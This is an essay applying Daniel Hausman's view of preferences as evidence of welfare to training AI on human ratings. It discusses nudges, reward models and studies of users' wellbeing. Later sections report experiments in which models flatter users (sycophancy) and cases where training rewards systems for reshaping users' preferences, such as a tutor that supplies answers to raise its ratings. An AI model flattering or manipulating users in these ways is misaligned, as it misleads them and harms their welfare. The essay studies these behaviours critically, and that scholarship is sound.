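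Mary's case is harder. She is a borderline diabetic who takes a second helping of chocolate mousse at a dinner party on Tuesday and regrets it on Wednesday. She knew what was in the mousse and what it might do to her, and nobody forced her. On Hausman's account of preference, she preferred to eat it. He sees no good way to establish that her true preference was to abstain. She may be someone who regularly gives in and feels guilty, or "a repressed epicure" who has not shaken off an ascetic upbringing.

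Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler rely on true preferences in their book *Nudge* (2008). A nudge is a way of arranging choices that predictably changes what people do without forbidding any option or significantly changing their economic incentives, such as putting fruit where cafeteria customers will see it first. Thaler and Sunstein want nudges to make people better off "as judged by themselves". But if people form their preferences in response to the nudge, they may be equally content whichever way they are nudged. An economist who says that one direction is better by their own standards has to assume that they have a hidden ranking that the situation did not influence. Infante and colleagues found the same strategy, which they call preference purification, in Hausman's 2012 book. In 2016 Hausman denied that Thaler and Sunstein needed to assume a rational agent inside each person,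 but by 2022 he agreed with Infante and colleagues that Thaler and Sunstein did need that assumption.

Hausman now justifies nudges by rules of thumb about what is usually good for people. To justify nudging customers towards fruit, a cafeteria owner needs to know only that fruit is healthier than mousse, that better health is good for people, and that mousse has no other generally important benefit. These claims are true of most people, not everyone, and few such generalisations have been rigorously tested. Hausman considers them a questionable basis for coercion but sufficient for a nudge, since anyone who wants the mousse can still take it. Government nudges usually cost money, so they involve some coercion through taxes.

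Extending the earlier illustration shows how a rule of thumb and a person's own preference can combine. Suppose that saving for retirement is better for 80% of employees like Jill, and that her preferences about saving are right 70% of the time. She prefers not to save. The probability that she is right is

(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 0.37.

Saving is still probably better for her, although her preference has reduced the probability from 0.8 to about 0.63. If her preferences were right 90% of the time, it would fall to about 0.31. In this model her preference outweighs the rule only if she is right more often than the rule is. An employer seldom knows which employees are good judges, so it is sensible to make enrolment the default and let people opt out, because those with firm, well-considered preferences are the most likely to do so.

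### Testing preferences without a theory of welfare

This depends on knowing roughly how reliable people's preferences are. Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, argues that Hausman and McPherson have not shown that self-interested preferences are reliable enough, or that they are in some other sense the best evidence of well-being. It can also be unclear which preferences count as self-interested. For example, a woman who wants a promotion so that she can support her parents has a preference about her own career, but she does not hold it for her own sake.

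This ambiguity is less damaging here than in a definition of welfare, because treating preferences that aim at one's own good as evidence of that good is not circular. The difficulty is practical, since an economist has to find out which preferences aim at the person's own good, and a total ranking mixes these with all the others.

The charge about reliability is more serious. To estimate r for Jill, an observer would have to compare her preferences with what was actually better for her in many cases, and would need a way to know what was better for her without relying on her preferences. Fumagalli argues that this is hard to do without a specific theory of welfare. Hausman accepts that an economist needs "some notion of what is good for people" (a phrase from the 2012 book, quoted by Hersch), but he thinks common knowledge provides it. People know that enjoyment usually makes a life better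 and illness usually makes it worse, and they knew this before philosophers had any agreed account of why.

Hersch raises a puzzle about this answer. If economists already know what is good for people, they could apply that knowledge directly and ignore preferences. He answers that common knowledge is enough only in obvious cases, and that economists use these cases to learn when people judge well. They can then rely on preferences in similar cases where common knowledge is not enough, such as whether school uniforms should be cotton or polyester. This is a reasonable way to test reliability without a theory. If parents usually choose comfortable, durable clothes for their children when the difference is obvious, their preference between two fabrics probably deserves some trust.

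It is unclear how common such cases are. Hausman conceded in 2016 that his conditions, taken together, are "often not met". Fumagalli accepts that economists can rely on preferences where the conditions hold, but concludes that the account applies to few choices and gives little guidance where nobody can tell whether they hold. He cites Hersch in support, though Hersch's main objection is different and applies even when the conditions are met. Common knowledge also supports other measures of welfare, such as life-satisfaction surveys. When a survey and people's preferences favour different policies, the evidential view gives no reason to follow the preferences.

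Suppose, in the earlier illustration, that Jill's preference favours A and her survey answers favour B, that each is right 80% of the time, and that their errors are independent. The probability that A is better is then 0.5. If the survey were right only 70% of the time, the probability would rise to about 0.63. An official therefore has to know which measure is more reliable, not just that both are fairly reliable.

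We can sometimes use common knowledge to choose between measures. Hersch cites experiments in which people reported being happier with their lives as a whole after finding a dime on a copy machine or receiving a chocolate bar. We don't need a theory to see that a dime does not much improve a life, so those answers were unreliable.

Another of his examples concerns colonoscopies. Daniel Kahneman and Donald Redelmeier found that patients' preferences were almost uncorrelated with the procedure's length (0.03) but fairly strongly correlated (0.67) with the average of the worst pain and the pain in the last three minutes. Patients may therefore prefer a longer procedure with more total pain if it ends gently. Hersch thinks the evidential view cannot resolve this conflict. But most people would agree that extra pain with no benefit is bad for a patient, so common knowledge counts against the preference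 unless the milder memory itself benefits her.

His example about economic growth is more difficult. Richard Easterlin found that richer people within a country tend to report more happiness, but the link between income and happiness is much weaker across countries and over time. Other economists dispute the finding. If it is correct, an official who measures welfare by income per head, as a guide to how far people can satisfy their preferences, will value growth much more than one who measures it by reported satisfaction. It is common knowledge that money and happiness usually benefit people, but not how to weigh one against the other.

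Hausman gives two reasons for favouring preferences over happiness in *Hedonism and Welfare Economics* (2010). He argues that "happiness" is too ambiguous, and the objections to identifying it with welfare too serious, for economists to abandon preference satisfaction as their measure. Ambiguity is a real drawback in a measure, but the second reason does not help him against Hersch. Happiness could be good evidence of welfare without being the same thing, which is what Hausman believes about preferences.

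His appeal to common knowledge therefore works only where the main theories of welfare agree. They agree about a good deal, including most illness, pain and severe poverty, but not about Sen's contented housewife. Hersch thinks common knowledge shows that she misjudges her own life. Someone who counts education and freedom as good in themselves would agree, but someone who believes that welfare is happiness could reply that she judges it correctly if she really is happy. Before an official can treat her preferences as evidence, he has to decide whether she is a good judge of her own welfare, and that requires deciding whether contentment is enough.

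## What this means for training AI on human preferences

A developer who trains an AI system on people's ratings also has to know when people are good judges of their own welfare. But Hausman's work has only limited documented links to AI alignment. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues reach conclusions similar to his but do not list him in their references. They criticise what they call the preferentist approach, which models people as roughly maximising the satisfaction of their preferences and counts an AI system as aligned if it also maximises the satisfaction of those preferences. In *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (2026), a research brief from the Technical University of Munich, Julia Li cites Hausman and McPherson on preference satisfaction as a proxy for welfare, and Hausman on misinformed preferences, but she does not apply his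 definition of preference or his evidential view to training.

Developers who expect this training to benefit users infer what a person prefers from the reply she picks, and then infer what is good for her from what she prefers. Either inference can be wrong even when the other is right.

### From choices to preferences

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) traces training on preference comparisons to revealed-preference theory, but the model that alignment researchers most often use does leave room for beliefs. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues state it as

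P(c) ∝ exp(β E[U(c)]).

P(c) is the probability that a person chooses option c. E[U(c)] is the option's expected utility, the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. The number β measures how reliably she picks the option with the higher expected utility. At zero she chooses at random, and as β grows she almost always picks the best option by her own lights. With only two options, the model becomes

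P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(E[U(A)] − E[U(B)]))).

Here, unlike in the ordinal theory, the size of the gap between two utilities is meaningful, because a larger gap makes the choice more predictable.

Suppose a rater cares only about accuracy, and gives an accurate reply a utility of 2 and an inaccurate one 0. Reply A is confident and false, while reply B is hesitant and true. She can't check either, and she thinks A has a 90% chance of being accurate and B a 40% chance. The expected utilities are then 1.8 and 0.8, and if β is 1 she picks A about 73% of the time. A developer who knows which reply is true, and assumes that she knows it too, will infer from the 73% that she values the false reply one unit more than the true one, when she actually values the true one two units more.

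Collecting more ratings would not correct this mistake. Random slips average out over many comparisons, but raters who share a false belief all err in the same direction. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also cite work by Armstrong and Mindermann on how little behaviour alone can reveal about what people want. Someone who maximises a utility function makes the same choices as someone who minimises its negative, so an observer must assume something about how people reason to tell the two apart. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people reason sensibly with limited time and attention. A system could then give more weight to a choice made after long thought, and could treat a failed plan as an attempt to reach a goal. This helps only as far as the assumption is true of the people concerned.

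### What raters' comparisons record

Even a rater with true beliefs may not be reporting a preference in Hausman's sense. Developers typically ask raters how well a reply follows instructions or how harmless it is. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the answers "goodness-of-a-kind" judgments, and in Hausman's terms they are partial evaluations. They differ from welfare preferences, which concern only what affects the person's own welfare, and from all-things-considered preferences, which include moral and social considerations. The latter correspond to Hausman's total evaluations. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories. Most might say yes, and that would be a fair guide to their immediate welfare, but some of them might oppose the model once they considered the law and the writers.

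Strictly speaking, a rater chooses which reply to click on. Her preference among the possible clicks, in Hausman's sense, would reflect her pay and the guidelines she has agreed to follow, as well as what she thinks of the replies. A rater who likes blunt answers may click on the polite one because the guidelines favour politeness. Her click shows that she prefers to click on the polite reply, but not that she would rather receive it.

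Developers then pool many raters' comparisons. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that this amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count, which scores each option by its place in each voter's ranking. A reply that would help one person enormously and mildly annoy two others can lose to a reply that does little for anyone. As with Jones and Smith's television, the pooled scores do not measure how much each person gains.

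A comparison also leaves out the person's reasons. In the book's tenth chapter, *Constructing Preferences* (2012), Hausman calls preferences the end of "a complicated and largely untold story". To form a total ranking, a person has to identify the options and their properties, work out what each might lead to and how likely that is, and weigh the considerations on each side. She can go wrong at any step, so Hausman thinks preferences, like judgments, are open to rational criticism.

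Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a similar model of human decisions, which they call "evaluate, commensurate, decide". Someone choosing between two replies about her poem might rank them separately for honesty and for kindness, combine these rankings into one, and then pick a reply. Hausman's idealised agent always ends up with a complete ranking, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow the combining step to leave gaps. They give the example of a person who must either stay in a democracy and face a severe risk of poverty or move to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may be unable to say that either option is better or that they are equally good. A standard reward model gives every reply a single number, so it cannot represent such a gap.

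On both accounts, people can have the same preference for different reasons. Two raters may prefer the same candid reply, one because it is honest and the other because it is short. They would disagree about a long, honest reply, but a developer couldn't tell that from their clicks. Asking raters for their reasons would help, and on Hausman's view it would also give developers a chance to find mistakes.

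### When users prefer replies that do not help them

Two recent sets of experiments measured both what users preferred and some aspect of how they fared. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to flatter users and agree with them too readily. They found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute in which an online community had judged them in the wrong, and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their actions. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model.

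After the live conversations, participants who had talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. Yet participants rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality across the three experiments. A developer who trained a model on those ratings would reward the replies that made people less willing to make amends.

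Good judgment seems to be the condition that fails here, because participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair". Telling them that a reply came from an AI did not reduce its influence. But Cheng and colleagues measured intentions shortly after the conversation, not how people's lives went, and they had no neutral reply for comparison. No outside judge established who was at fault in the real conflicts. The conclusion that the sycophantic replies were worse for users depends on the assumption that people usually benefit from seeing their own faults and mending relationships. Common knowledge supports this for ordinary quarrels, but not for someone whose partner mistreats her.

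Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, followed people for longer and measured their wellbeing directly. They adjusted the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make five versions that ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. The warmer versions joked, expressed emotion and talked about themselves. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had one conversation and returned a month later.

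In the first session, users rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference was 4 points. Users of the relationship-seeking versions still became more attached, reporting about 6 points more sadness when conversations ended. Questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness and general wellbeing showed no discernible benefit, with estimated differences of 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health and 0.04 for social health.

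So a preference for the warmer model in the first session was poor evidence that it would improve a person's health or social life, though it was not evidence of harm either. Kirk and colleagues found that the warmer versions left people in a slightly better mood after each conversation, by about 2.5 points, but this advantage shrank over the month. Someone who identifies welfare with pleasure could count that as a small benefit. Ratings of helpfulness did not favour the warmer versions at any stage, so a developer who asked about helpfulness would have avoided this error. Asking about helpfulness would not have been enough in the sycophancy experiments, where people overrated the quality of the advice itself.

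Suppose a user asks whether to send an angry email. Reply A explains what she has misunderstood. Its benefit to her is 6, and she rates it 6. Reply B praises her for standing up for herself. Its benefit is only 3, but she rates it 8. Training on ratings selects B, even though A benefits her more.

If her actual preferences constitute her welfare, and her ratings express them, B is better for her and the benefit scores are wrong. If her informed preferences constitute it, B is better for her if she would still prefer it with all the facts. But she may have mistaken praise for an impartial assessment, and if she would prefer A once she knew this, A is better for her. On the evidential view, A can be better for her even if she would prefer B with all the facts. Her rating is some reason to favour B, but an observer who knows that praise inflates ratings should give it less weight.

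Training also changes how much the ratings are worth as evidence. Suppose there are two more possible replies:

| Reply | Benefit | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 8 |
| C | 1 | 2 |
| D | 5 | 5 |

These four replies form six pairs, and the user rates the more beneficial reply higher in four of them, so her preferences are right two-thirds of the time. But a system that always gives the highest-rated reply will give her B, which is only the third most beneficial. Training pushes a system toward highly rated replies, including any that are rated highly for reasons unrelated to benefit. A developer who measures how reliable preferences are on ordinary replies may therefore overestimate how reliable they are on the trained system's replies.

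### Preferences that the AI has shaped

When a system deals with the same person many times, it can raise its ratings by changing her preferences. Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, argue that if developers ignore such influence, it will likely be optimal under standard objectives. For example, suppose a tutoring system meets a student 20 times. If it explains each problem, she rates it 7 every time, for a total of 140. If it supplies the answers instead, she rates it 4 for the first five sessions. By then she has lost the habit of working things out, and she rates it 9 for the other fifteen, for a total of 155. Training for the highest total favours supplying the answers, even though nobody intended to change her preferences.

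On the constitutive view, it is hard to explain what went wrong if her actual preferences are what count, because by the end she is getting what she prefers. On the evidential view, if the system would have produced her preference whether or not the answers were good for her, that preference is no more informative about her welfare than default enrolment in a retirement plan is about an employee's. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) similarly distinguishes satisfying an induced preference from the flourishing that comes with informed commitments that a person endorses on reflection and can revise.

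The trial by Kirk and colleagues found some evidence of this kind of influence. After a month, users of the warmer versions were about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, but a single conversation had no detectable effect a month later. A company that surveyed demand at the end of the trial would have found more interest in AI companions, partly because of the ones it had already supplied.

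Influence does not always make a preference worse evidence of welfare. A good teacher changes what her students want, and their later preferences may be more reliable because they know more. Developers therefore need a way to tell education from manipulation, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that how to do this is not obvious.

### Reasons to follow preferences anyway

The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the best-known case for aligning AI with human preferences. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he proposes that a machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences, and that it should begin uncertain about what they are and learn about them from human behaviour. This uncertainty gives the machine a reason to ask before it acts. By preferences Russell means everything a person might care about, however far in the future. This is close to Hausman's total evaluation and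 much broader than a rating, so the objection that raters' comparisons are narrow applies more to current methods than to Russell's goal. But if Hausman is right, the broader notion takes the target further from welfare, because it includes the causes people care about and the duties they recognise.

Russell's proposal can work without that link between preference and welfare. An assistant has a reason to help Abigail campaign for a Republican Senate even if victory would bring her nothing, because the campaign is hers to pursue. Many people also think others should respect an adult's decision to take a badly paid job she loves, or to spend her savings on a boat, even when they expect her to regret it. Hausman's case for satisfying preferences, which treats them as evidence of what is good for people, offers little support for this view, but he is writing about governments and economists.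 An assistant is closer to a lawyer with a client, because it acts for someone who has asked for its help.

Respect for people's choices justifies only part of current training. It supports doing what a user asks, after telling her what she needs to know, but not giving her whatever strangers rated highly or satisfying a wish that the system induced in her. An assistant can respect a user's choice to hear only encouragement, but the participants who mistook flattery for a fair assessment had not made that choice.

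### Other targets for alignment

Alternatively, the system could infer and satisfy a person's informed preferences, on the assumption that these match, or nearly match, what is good for her. Developers would then have to decide which of her views are mistaken. This risks paternalism, because the system could overrule her on behalf of a better-informed version of her whom nobody can consult. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider this only a partial solution. They argue that people also change their values by choice, for example by practising an art form until they appreciate it, and that the new preferences need not be better informed than the old ones.

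They would instead align an assistant with the standards of its role. A good assistant, they say, admits uncertainty about what a person wants, leaves hard choices to her, and may refuse to help her harm others. They think ratings already serve this purpose in practice, because raters judge whether replies meet standards such as helpfulness and truthfulness. Like Hausman, they treat preferences as evidence, but of what meets a standard and not directly of what benefits the user. In the email case, reply A could better meet the standards of a good adviser, and no one would need to measure its benefit.

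Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to negotiate these standards, so that nobody has to supply a complete theory of welfare. Still, any standard of helpfulness contains some view of what helps people, and a user who rejects that view may find the assistant paternalistic. Li adds that how good the standards are could depend on whether a community has the institutions to deliberate about them. Groups without those institutions might have to accept standards that others chose.

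*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman and colleagues, 2025) proposes "thick" models of value. Li explains that a thick value comes with a justification that others can examine, while a thin one gives little reason why anyone should adopt it. Aligning AI with thin values could entrench norms that arose from addiction, manipulation or unequal power. The proposal assumes that people can tell a sound justification from a poor one, and this could make it paternalistic. The system might give less weight to a person's preference if she simply likes something or cannot explain well why it matters to her.

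Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models addresses users' wellbeing more directly. It asks Claude to give weight to a user's long-term flourishing as well as her immediate interests, but it does not define flourishing. It appeals to what people have learned about being a good presence in someone's life, including that flattery is corrosive and paternalism is disrespectful. It also allows a user to rely on Claude in ways she would endorse on reflection. The appeal to shared wisdom resembles Hausman's appeal to common knowledge. It gives clear guidance about reply B, but much less about a user who is content with a life that others find too narrow. Claude would have to guess what she would endorse on reflection, and could either impose someone else's idea of flourishing on her or leave her with preferences that her circumstances have limited.
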